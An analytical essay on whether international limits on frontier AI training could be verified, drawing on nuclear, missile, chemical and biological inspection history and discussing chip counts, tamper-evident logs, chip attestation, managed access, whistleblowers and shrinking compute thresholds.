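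Their 2025 chapter adds that governments could make military AI easier to recognise by giving it digital watermarks or running it on separate hardware, much as the superpowers made missiles recognisable by putting them in silos. But a missile in a silo can't launch a weather satellite, whereas an army can make extensive use of a general model, as the Pentagon did with Claude in Iran. A state could therefore avoid the watermark by using the civilian version.

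States might refuse to limit even a technology that inspectors could easily check, if they valued it highly enough. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that success depends on how desirable and how feasible a limit is. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its horror, which includes cruelty, indiscriminate harm and the danger of destabilising relations between states. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons, but states have been much readier to give up chemical weapons because those are less useful. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it, whether they can verify that others do, and how many countries must agree.

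Frontier AI does badly on most of these criteria. Its military value is high and rising. A ban on "military AI" would be too vague to enforce, although a limit on the computing power used in training could be precise. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so a laboratory could accidentally break a limit on dangerous abilities. Accidents can destroy an agreement. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, and British and German restraint over bombing cities soon collapsed. Verification is hard partly because a state can change its software as soon as the inspectors leave.

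Few countries can afford to train the most advanced models, which is encouraging for arms control, but companies make many of the decisions that an agreement would have to restrain. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes frontier laboratories as able to alter global security faster than states can design regulations.

### Could superintelligence be an exception?

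Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think an agreement against developing superintelligence has much better prospects. Building superintelligence would require the largest data centres, which should set it apart from most civilian AI work. Since nobody has built it yet, no economy or army depends on it. Together, these two features would take superintelligence out of the dead zone and put it among the easiest technologies to control.

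They also think that checks could be far from perfect and still be enough, because a race is so dangerous that each state would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with nothing. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better whenever q exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. But this depends on the state believing that winning the race would be worth little. If it thought that racing alone would bring it 12, it would race no matter how likely its rival was to hold back.

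The claim that superintelligence is not yet integrated is true of the finished system but much less so of the work leading to it. The frontier models of 2026 are general commercial products, including the Mythos class that Anthropic at first held back. The same model can write software for a bank, help an army choose targets and speed up research on its own successor. Daley points out that a single cluster of chips in a data centre may also serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

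The size of a training run is still a useful clue, because very large runs require chips and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bases its threshold on the amount of computation, but concedes that new development methods would weaken this approach. Katzke and Futerman say in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power. OpenAI's recent progress suggests that training has become more efficient since they wrote.

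A limit based on the size of training runs cannot separate superintelligence from next year's commercial model. States could accept this and restrict every large training run, whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention that between the world wars, the great powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, to make mechanised armies easier to detect, but the cost to the economy might well have been too high. A limit on all large training runs would be easier to check than a limit on military ones, but AI companies would lose products they had expected to sell.

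### What private ownership adds

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state that admits inspectors also benefits from the agreement, so it can weigh those benefits against the risks of inspection. With private AI, the government signs the agreement, but a company has to admit the inspectors. A monitor checking whether a training run had stayed within the limit could learn, as Daley warns, how a laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process.

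Suppose an agreement is worth 100 to a country, but leaks from inspections would cause losses of 20 to its armed forces and 50 to its leading AI company. The country would gain 30 overall, so its government should sign. But the company would get only a tiny share of the general benefit in return for its loss, so it has good reason to lobby against the agreement or obstruct the inspectors. The government could compensate it, but only the company knows what its secrets are worth, and it would gain by exaggerating. If the company's loss were instead 90, the agreement would leave the country worse off, but a government that counted only the military losses would still sign.

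A rival state could pass what its inspectors learned to its own AI companies. A commercial secret may also be a military one, because a training method that produces a better programming assistant may also produce a better tool for breaking into networks. A laboratory that turned inspectors away to protect such a method would look just like one hiding a forbidden training run. American officials wrongly took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and a foreign government could as easily misread a company's obstruction.

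Private ownership can also make inspection safer. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to do less damage in a country with a free press, at sites that belong to civilian firms with no part in national security. Much about such a country is already public, and an inspector would find few military secrets nearby.

A rival can check some limits on what companies sell without an inspection, by buying access to the model and testing it. In 2025 Vaynman and Volpe expected commercial incentives to keep major advances in AI fairly visible, but warned that this visible activity could hide military work. A rival also learns little about training from what companies sell, so a limit on training would still require giving inspectors the kind of access that companies most want to refuse.

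The advantage of civilian sites also shrinks as AI companies take on military work, because inspectors may find military secrets in the same buildings. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters away from the computers that run AI for the armed forces. This would make inspections safer for the government, but the company would lose some freedom to move its chips between customers.

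## How have treaties inspected private industry before?

Arms control inspectors have been going into private factories since the 1920s. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles restricted what German industry could make. Germany had about 7,000 factories, and many of them could produce both military and commercial goods. As Vaynman and Volpe recount, the Allied commission told its inspectors to separate general machinery from machinery meant for war production. They often couldn't, and the arms maker Rheinmetall went on producing artillery disguised as railway work.

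Germany had little choice but to accept inspections because it had lost a war. Later inspection schemes needed the agreement of governments, which in turn needed their companies to cooperate. Nuclear, missile and chemical inspectors gained access to private industry on those terms, but a plan for biological inspectors failed.

### West Germany and the nuclear inspectors

In early 1967, as negotiators were nearing agreement on the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German politicians and scientists complained that the International Atomic Energy Agency would send inspectors from communist countries, who would steal their industry's secrets. Hughes (1967) surveyed these complaints for the US State Department in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. One member of parliament feared that the Soviet Union would also hold back German firms by accusing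 their civilian projects of hiding a weapons programme.

American officials replied that a country could veto any individual inspector and that the procedures did not permit industrial espionage. They suggested that Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, might do the inspecting for a transition period. Hughes doubted these answers would settle the matter, because he thought the deeper grievance was political. Many West Germans believed the treaty would make their country permanently inferior to Britain and France, and suspected Washington and Moscow of dealing behind their backs, but trade secrets were perhaps easier to complain about in public.

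Companies that made nuclear fuel, though, did worry about industrial espionage. *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs* records a conversation in which a German named Ramisch contradicted an ambassador who had called it a dead issue. Ramisch said that small adjustments to the fuel could be worth a lot of money in the long run, and that some American fuel makers shared the concern.

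In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open US civil nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so that German firms would not be the only ones under inspection. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty with conditions in November 1969, according to the National Security Archive. IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020) reproduces these conditions, which said that inspections had to leave Euratom's rights unaffected and that the government would postpone ratification while Euratom negotiated with the IAEA. Euratom and the IAEA signed an agreement in 1973. Tsuzaki's *West Germany's Diplomatic Actions* (2014) calls this agreement an essential precondition for West German ratification.

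The agency's standard agreement of the early 1970s set out procedures to address these worries. Routine inspections take place at agreed "strategic points". Inspectors can read sensitive design documents at the plant instead of taking copies away. If a government asks, they can measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves a secret step in the process without seeing the step itself.

The limits on access also helped Iraq hide a weapons programme. Inspectors discovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991, although part of it was in buildings at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the agency adopted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. The protocol also lets those countries use managed access, which means they can hide secrets that are irrelevant to compliance during an inspection.

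### Soviet inspectors at the gates of Hercules

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It also let each country watch one of the other's missile plants around the clock. The Soviet Union chose a plant in Magna, Utah, that belonged to the Hercules Corporation and had made motors for the Pershing II missile until June 1987. It was the only American defence plant that Soviet personnel inspected continuously, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

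Hercules was still making other rocket motors at the plant, and 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. Before the inspectors arrived, workers put up two miles of double fence around the 185-acre site and built a single exit road for vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet team could not enter the plant, but it could watch the traffic leaving, patrol the fence, and inspect any vehicle carrying a missile stage, or cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. American escorts went everywhere with the inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more", in the words of the general in charge.

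The public record has more detail on one politician's fears than on what Hercules did. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah predicted that the inspectors would be trained intelligence agents, and he worried about defence companies within the 31-mile radius where they could travel, according to Deseret News' *Work done — Russian inspectors to go home*. Hercules gave all its employees and managers security training. The general praised the company's cooperation "after a difficult start".

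The inspections lasted 13 years, until May 2001, and the treaty obligation remained in force after another company, Alliant Techsystems, took over the plant. An American official called the arrangement proof that adversaries could cooperate in this way. An Alliant spokesman declined to comment, so the praise comes only from the government.

Other companies let Soviet inspectors in. The inspectors had "the run of the place" at General Dynamics' missile plant in San Diego, an Air Force spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Snap-Check Defense Plant*. Private industry also supplied inspectors. At the Soviet plant in Votkinsk, up to 23 of the 30 Americans worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services.

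Hercules was easy to inspect. It relied on military contracts and had already stopped making the banned motor, so it lost no product under the treaty. The inspectors' job was also simple, because a missile stage several metres long cannot fit in a small van. Fences and size checks would not stop model weights from leaving a data centre over a cable.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers the entire chemical industry in 193 countries. It opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997, and forbids members to make, hold or use chemical weapons. Many ordinary products need the same ingredients as poison gas. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be used to make both ink and mustard gas. Members therefore have to collect information from their companies and declare it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends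 inspectors to check it.

How much a company must reveal depends on what it makes and in what quantity. The treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate industry uses them. The last column of the table comes from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Type of chemical | Example | Declared above (per year) | Open to routine inspection above (per year) | Inspections in 2025 |
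|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams for most permitted uses | Every declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 130 |

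These thresholds spare most small firms and university laboratories and keep inspections fairly light. Inspections in 2024 averaged about 18 inspector-days for each Schedule 2 site and 8 for each plant in the last group, based on figures in OPCW (2025). Inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that nobody on the site is making a Schedule 1 chemical, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (2024). Government officials escort them throughout.

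Chemical companies feared that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. The temperature, pressure or catalyst that makes a process cheap may be worth more than the patent on the product, and firms often keep such details out of patents because patents are public. Governments and companies tested whether inspectors could do their job without learning these secrets. From 1988 several countries held trial inspections at working chemical plants, including one in West Virginia in 1989, and Britain held practice inspections at its own military sites. These trials gave negotiators some experience to draw on when they wrote the rules.

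The rules on managed access are most detailed for challenge inspections. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit sample tests to the chemicals the treaty covers, and inspectors can set their instruments to ignore everything else. Crucially, a host that hides something must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not breaking the treaty.

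The host can also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. Suppose a site has 50 buildings and they may enter ten. If one building holds illegal equipment, they have a 20% chance of choosing it. If five do, they have a 69% chance of choosing at least one. The method protects most of the site's secrets and works better against a large violation than a small one.

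Under the challenge procedure, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection anywhere on its territory, declared or not. The accused country has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member requested one in 2024, according to the OPCW, or in any earlier year. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. A power that nobody has used in more than 25 years probably deters cheating less than its drafters hoped.

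The United States added its own limits in the 1998 law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect. If a company does not consent to a routine inspection, officials must get an administrative warrant. A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Samples may not leave the country for analysis. The president may also refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, although the treaty gives no such right. The warrants have some basis in the treaty, which lets a host country take account of its constitutional rules on searches, but the presidential veto weakens the promise that inspectors can go anywhere. The law also lets companies claim against the US government if an inspector leaks their secrets.

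Inspections of the chemical industry have become routine. The OPCW completed its 3,000th in August 2015 (OPCW, 2015) and carried out 200 in 39 countries in 2025. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but warned in March 2026 that travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from finishing that year's inspections. China, which has the largest chemical industry, received its 500th inspection in 2024, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

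A clean record at declared factories is little evidence that a government has no hidden weapons programme. Inspectors have had far more trouble with the former Syrian government than with chemical companies. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but in March 2026, 19 of the 26 problems that inspectors had found in its declarations were still unresolved, and more than 100 places may have been involved in its programme.

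### The failed biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It has 189 members, according to Trust & Verify (2025), but no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add inspectors. The final draft, in 2001, would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and vaccine plants and accept short visits to a random selection of them. The host government would have decided how much to show the visitors. Members could also have requested investigations of suspected violations.

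American drug companies feared that inspectors would learn how they grew their organisms. A chemical firm can give inspectors a sample and limit the test to a list of banned substances, but a drug maker's sample may contain the production organism itself, which a thief could grow in another laboratory. An innocent company might also suffer if a news report about germ weapons named it. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, was more willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions than routine visits.

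On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that more work on it would not help. He argued that it would not catch cheats, would put biodefence work and business secrets at risk, and would weaken export controls. Some developing countries had wanted the protocol to loosen the controls that the United States and its allies apply to biological equipment.

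Drug makers contributed to the failure, but I doubt they decided it. Negotiators had already weakened the visits to satisfy industry, and the United States still refused to continue. Visits might also have exposed secret American work. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that, for defensive research, American agencies had built a small germ-production plant from commercial equipment and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax.

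The companies' main influence may have been indirect. Each concession to business secrecy made the visits less likely to find anything, which strengthened the government's argument that they were not worth having. Progress since then has been slow. In December 2024, according to UNODA, one country's objection kept members from agreeing even to recommend two new bodies, one to review science and the other to promote cooperation.

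### Why chemical makers accepted inspection

Chemical companies had a bad reputation to repair. In the 1980s Iraq made poison gas with ingredients and equipment from Western firms, a German company helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant, and a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Inspection gave honest companies a way to distinguish themselves from those that had supplied Iraq and Libya. Drug makers had no comparable link with weapons, so they had less to gain from an inspector's approval and more to fear from an accusation.

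Staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention would have been expensive for the United States because the treaty bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The American chemical industry's association, which was lobbying for ratification, warned that failure to ratify could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, days before it took effect. The proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention carried no similar penalty, and the U.S. market was large enough that American drug makers could ignore a treaty their country had not joined.

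Chemical companies had also helped to shape the rules. They advised negotiators through the 1980s, took part in the trial inspections, and backed a ban on chemical weapons at a conference with governments in Canberra in 1989. American drug makers engaged later, mostly to prevent inspection visits. Their experience of foreign inspectors was also discouraging, as in 1994, when Pfizer had to show Russian officials around two plants under an agreement meant to settle suspicions about Russia's own weapons programme.

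Many drug makers produce enough chemicals for their plants to fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they accept its inspectors there, so greater secrecy alone doesn't explain why they objected to inspections of biology. Because a biological weapon can be grown from one vial, no threshold in tonnes could exempt harmless work from those inspections.

### Which of these conditions AI companies meet

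Training a frontier AI model takes large numbers of chips, so a threshold based on computing power could exempt nearly everyone who isn't training one, much as the chemical thresholds exempt small laboratories. The finished weights are more like a drug maker's production organism, because a thief needs only one copy.

Companies in all these industries have accepted inspection most readily when inspectors had a narrow question to answer. Checking whether cargo is longer than 3.68 metres, for example, reveals nothing about how to make a rocket motor. Checking how much computing power a company has used might be nearly as safe. Asking what a model can do, or what the company is training it for, would bring inspectors much closer to the methods that competitors want.

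METR's reviews of AI companies resemble the chemical industry's trials, but METR is an American organisation and the companies invited it. A trial with inspectors from a rival country would be a much better test of whether a company could protect its secrets, and it could be held before any treaty exists. The chemical industry's trials began about five years before governments signed the chemical weapons treaty.

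No treaty yet penalizes an AI company for refusing inspection, although governments could do so, as the US export order of June 2026 showed. A treaty could make access to foreign markets or advanced chips depend on accepting inspectors, as the chemical treaty did with trade. Companies would also want their competitors inspected, including Chinese ones. China has hosted 500 chemical inspections, which is encouraging, but it might be far more protective of its AI laboratories than of its chemical plants.

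Companies inspected under earlier treaties gave up little business, and this is the condition that AI companies are furthest from meeting. Hercules had stopped making Pershing motors before the inspectors came, and chemical companies had no nerve gas business to lose. They accepted inspections so that they could keep selling their existing products. A limit on large training runs would stop an AI company from making its next product, and inspectors would check that it complied.

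## How could limits on company-run AI be verified?

A milder agreement would let AI companies keep making new products but require them to announce each large training run. Daley considers one in which the United States and China forbid any run above a set amount of computation unless the developer has declared it in advance and accepted monitoring. Each government would get early warning of the other's progress without having to slow its own.

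Even this modest bargain appeals only to countries that expect the race to continue, because a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would lose by announcing it. Daley assumes that both governments want the warning, and asks what they would have to observe to get it and what else they would give away.

National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and other owners of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A technical secretariat, run jointly by the United States and China, would receive narrow extracts, compare them with chip counts and other evidence, and request a visit when something did not match. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) points out that people who borrow from nuclear history often confuse IAEA safeguards, which apply inside a country, with arms control verification, in which rival states check each other.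 Company-run AI needs both, because the US government has to find out what its companies are doing before it can show China that they have kept the rules.

The table gives one way to divide the work.

| Method | AI company | Cloud provider | Government | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Lists chips it owns or rents | Lists serial numbers, locations and transfers | Checks lists against sales and customs records | Sales records exist, but no complete register |
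| Site declarations | Names the sites where it trains | Names every large data centre | Passes the list to the secretariat | Needs only a law |
| Power and satellite evidence | Explains unusual demand | Shares meter readings | Collects images and utility records | In use |
| Tamper-evident logs | Records every training run | Records who used which chips and for how long | Punishes false entries | Common in other software, experimental for AI training |
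| Reports signed by chips | Trains only on chips that can report | Installs the chips and guards them from tampering | Agrees with its rival which hardware to trust | Basic versions on sale, treaty version only a design |
| Managed access | Answers inspectors without showing its methods | Opens its buildings | Admits and escorts inspectors | Routine for chemicals, untried between AI rivals |
| Whistleblowers | Tells staff how to report | Tells staff how to report | Protects and rewards them | Exists |

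### Counting chips and visiting sites

Large training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few manufacturers make. Nvidia's widely used H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days.

The count has to be very accurate. If a country held three million such chips and its inventory missed 1% of them, the missing 30,000 would be nearly enough for an undeclared training run. A violator could buy chips through front companies, hide some it bought before the count began, or report working chips as scrapped. AI developers could supply only part of the inventory, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Cloud companies and other owners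 would have to do most of the counting. An honest inventory would also reveal to a rival how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, and to competitors what a firm could train next.

Inspectors would then visit some of the declared sites to check that the chips were there and doing what the owner had said. Suppose a country declares 100 sites and inspectors visit ten, chosen at random. If one site is hiding an undeclared run, they have a 10% chance of choosing it. If five sites are cheating, they have a 42% chance of choosing at least one. If inspectors chose ten of the 100 sites again at random every three months, their chance of finding a single violator would rise to 34% over a year, but only if it cheated all year. A 90-day run might be under way for just one round of inspections.

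Inspectors can improve these odds by skipping sites too small to matter. If only 20 of the 100 sites could hold 32,000 chips, and a violator needed all of those chips in one place, visiting ten of the 20 at random would find the violator's site half the time. Sampling cannot find a site that is missing from the list. The list is also sensitive, because a rival could use it to choose which buildings to watch and, in a war, which ones to bomb.

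### Watching the power supply

Electricity use can reveal an undeclared site. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 32,000 chips need about 45 megawatts day and night. Satellite images can show the substations and cooling equipment, and utilities have to plan for demand on that scale. Governments and private researchers already collect this kind of evidence without anyone's permission.

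A violator could generate its own electricity, or split the run among smaller sites connected by fast cables. Hiding the run in a declared data centre that also serves customers would be easier, because nobody there would find a 45-megawatt load suspicious. This is a particular weakness of monitoring commercial AI, since plutonium plants seldom also serve millions of ordinary users.

Detailed meter readings could help distinguish training from ordinary service, because the two load the chips differently. The same readings would also show when a laboratory ran its experiments and how often its equipment failed. Daley warns that a rival could combine the readings with satellite images, job advertisements and published research to work out when the next model was due.

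### Records that nobody can rewrite

A log becomes tamper-evident if each entry contains a short mathematical fingerprint of the one before. Altering an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. The secretariat would need to hold only the latest fingerprint to notice the change, so the company could keep the log on its own computers. Software engineers have used this technique for years, including for public records of the certificates that identify websites.

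The technique does not stop a company from making a false entry. To catch one, inspectors could pick a short stretch of the recorded training at random, rerun it on a sealed computer and check whether the result matched the weights the company had saved. The computer would need access to the weights and the data, but would have to keep both hidden from the inspectors. The computer scientists Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed related ways of checking which data went into a model, but the methods are not ready for use in a treaty.

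A company could also split its training into several runs so that every entry was true but none reached the threshold. Four runs of 3 × 10^25 operations, each starting where the last one stopped, add up to 1.2 × 10^26. The agreement would therefore have to count all the training behind a model. If firms in several countries each did part of that training, no single cloud provider would have the full record.

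Some AI chips can already sign a statement of their identity and software, using a secret key that the manufacturer builds in. Cloud customers use this process, called attestation, to check that they are renting a genuine chip with approved software. To verify a treaty, the chip would also have to count its operations, or record which other chips it worked with, and sign the result without revealing the model or the data. A violator might extract a key and sign false reports, or use older chips that cannot report.

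The two governments would also have to trust the manufacturer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Washington would have similar doubts about a report signed by a Huawei chip. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists checks on how chips are used among the methods that still need significant research.

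### Inspectors and informants

If the records did not match the chip count, the secretariat would ask for managed access, as chemical weapons inspectors can. Inspectors might read serial numbers, count racks and trace the cables that join thousands of chips into one machine, while the company covered its screens and locked away its code. The inspectors could still learn how the laboratory arranges its equipment. Before they arrived, the company could stop the run, copy the unfinished model elsewhere and finish it later. Daley argues that if an inspection finds a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model, it provides information but no warning. He wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and escalating penalties, such as closer inspection and then loss of access to the other country's market.

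Software may be able to do some of the inspecting. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Each could examine a program before it ran on data that the others kept private. Unlike a human inspector, a program can discard everything except the answer to an agreed question. The demonstration is a real prototype, but the organisations had chosen to cooperate, and none was trying to hide a forbidden training run from the others.

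Informants can report a site that is missing from every list. Scher recommends secure and anonymous channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. California already protects some AI company employees who report serious dangers to American officials, but this protection does not cover reports to a foreign inspector. Companies would worry that a resentful employee could use the channel to leak trade secrets. To prevent reports, a violator could keep the team small, hide the project's purpose from most members, and threaten the rest.

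Whistleblowing would probably work better in the United States, where AI researchers often change employers and talk to journalists, than in a Chinese laboratory under state secrecy laws. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a secret project may need very few staff, leaving fewer people who could report it.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley mainly argues that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. A company that fears what a rival could infer from its records will hand over fewer of them. Fewer records leave more doubt about compliance, so the rival asks for greater access, which makes the company more afraid. Better AI analysis can detect cheating from fewer records, but it can also extract more secrets from those records and from ones the rival stored years earlier.

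A better tool for analyzing a laboratory's logs can make verification worse if it leads the laboratory to share less data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that daily logs give a rival a 70% chance of detecting a forbidden run and reveal little else. A new tool raises the chance to 80% but also lets the rival predict the laboratory's release dates. The laboratory then agrees to share only monthly totals, which give the rival just a 55% chance of detection even with the new tool.

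Domestic politics can drive the same cycle. A country can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. In the debate over a complete test ban, both sides could draw on real facts about this method. Opponents stressed how much a cheater could hide, and supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. Daley expects the same argument over AI, in which opponents of an agreement treat every conceivable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify it. An AI company that opposed the agreement would be well placed to supply examples.

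He proposes two remedies. The first, which he calls filterability, would require monitors to separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and would let the inspected side check what the monitors had collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would hold against a hostile government. The second is to test possible ways of cheating under agreed conditions, and independently repeat the tests, before the methods become a subject of political argument.

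The cycle is a risk but is not inevitable. The satellites that monitored missile silos in the 1970s largely avoided it because they revealed little about how to defeat the missiles inside. A chip that reported only a single total might avoid it too. Daley's warning applies most strongly to methods that collect detailed data and depend on the other side ignoring most of it.

### The shrinking threshold

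For decades the IAEA has used eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, but the amount of computation needed for a dangerous AI model keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, and estimated that the computation developers needed to reach a given point on the scale fell about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years.

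The run that needed 32,000 chips would then need about 900, drawing a little over one megawatt, which is less than many ordinary factories use. In the country with three million chips, an inventory would have to be accurate to 0.03% to detect 900 missing chips, and inspectors could no longer skip the smaller sites.

The sixfold figure is uncertain because it depends on how much extra computation improves a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues could measure in only three families of models. Their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses three, which would still cut the computation required by almost 90% in two years. It adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, and concludes that monitors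 would have to cover more and more hardware or cover a very wide range of it from the start.

Some of this erosion has already happened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A rule requiring companies to declare training runs above 10^26 operations would have missed them. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have been above the threshold. If so, the rule would have covered the most powerful models but missed several others.

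Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of gains. The lower threshold also subjects more ordinary products to inspection, along with more companies that have secrets to protect.

Governments could limit a measure closer to a model's ability, such as its pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this loss, and cross each one only when they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. In response, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But he listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit, including that it takes no account of the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A limit on loss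 would also be harder to verify than one on computation, because only someone with access to the model and the test data can measure loss.

Daley still defends computation as a warning sign for the near term, but expects that negotiators will have to replace it. He notes that a finished model can gain new abilities from more computing power to reason with, without a new training run for a company to declare.

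### Checking the research itself

A treaty that limited only training runs would leave companies free to find better methods, which make the threshold shrink. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore asks how governments could verify a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Such a ban would go much further than Daley's agreement and would be part of a treaty that halted the development of superintelligence.

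Research is harder to detect than training. According to an earlier study that Scher cites, developers could have used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide to work out about half of the innovations behind two leading open models. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips. The number of people who can advance frontier AI research is also small, probably in the tens of thousands.

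Scher lists 28 methods, some of which prevent cheating rather than detect it. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, both of which exist today, to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. Inspectors could also interview researchers. At known companies he prefers automated checks, in which an AI system reads the firm's code and searches users' requests to the firm's models for forbidden experiments. The system would call in a human only when it found something. It would have to be hard to fool, and inspectors would need proof that the company had shown it all the code.

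Under one of his proposals, inspectors could require every training run on the biggest computing clusters, which would be monitored, to use methods that were already known or had nothing to do with frontier AI. A team that had secretly developed a better method would need those clusters to train a large model with it. A secret project could still use its own chips, but the rule would keep it from taking a discovery made on a few hundred chips and using it on a few hundred thousand.

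Other methods would change daily life at an AI company. Full-time auditors could work inside it, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Software could record what researchers did on their work computers, and several employees from different departments could be required to sign regular statements that nobody was doing banned work. Scher admits that governments could misuse such powers for surveillance or political repression.

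He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and thinks it gets worse as AI improves. A hidden project now needs both chips and rare experts, and either can reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research, it will need only the chips. He is unsure whether countries could verify a research ban, which seems right because many of the best methods do not exist yet.

### How long could a pause last?

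Detecting a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier development, with one six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and by copying what the leader has already discovered, and copying supplies 81% of its progress at first. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap, and the leader has that long to notice and restart.

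The time a cheating follower needs to catch up shrinks because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months. A ten-month limit for detecting cheating would therefore be short enough at the start of the pause but too long a year later.

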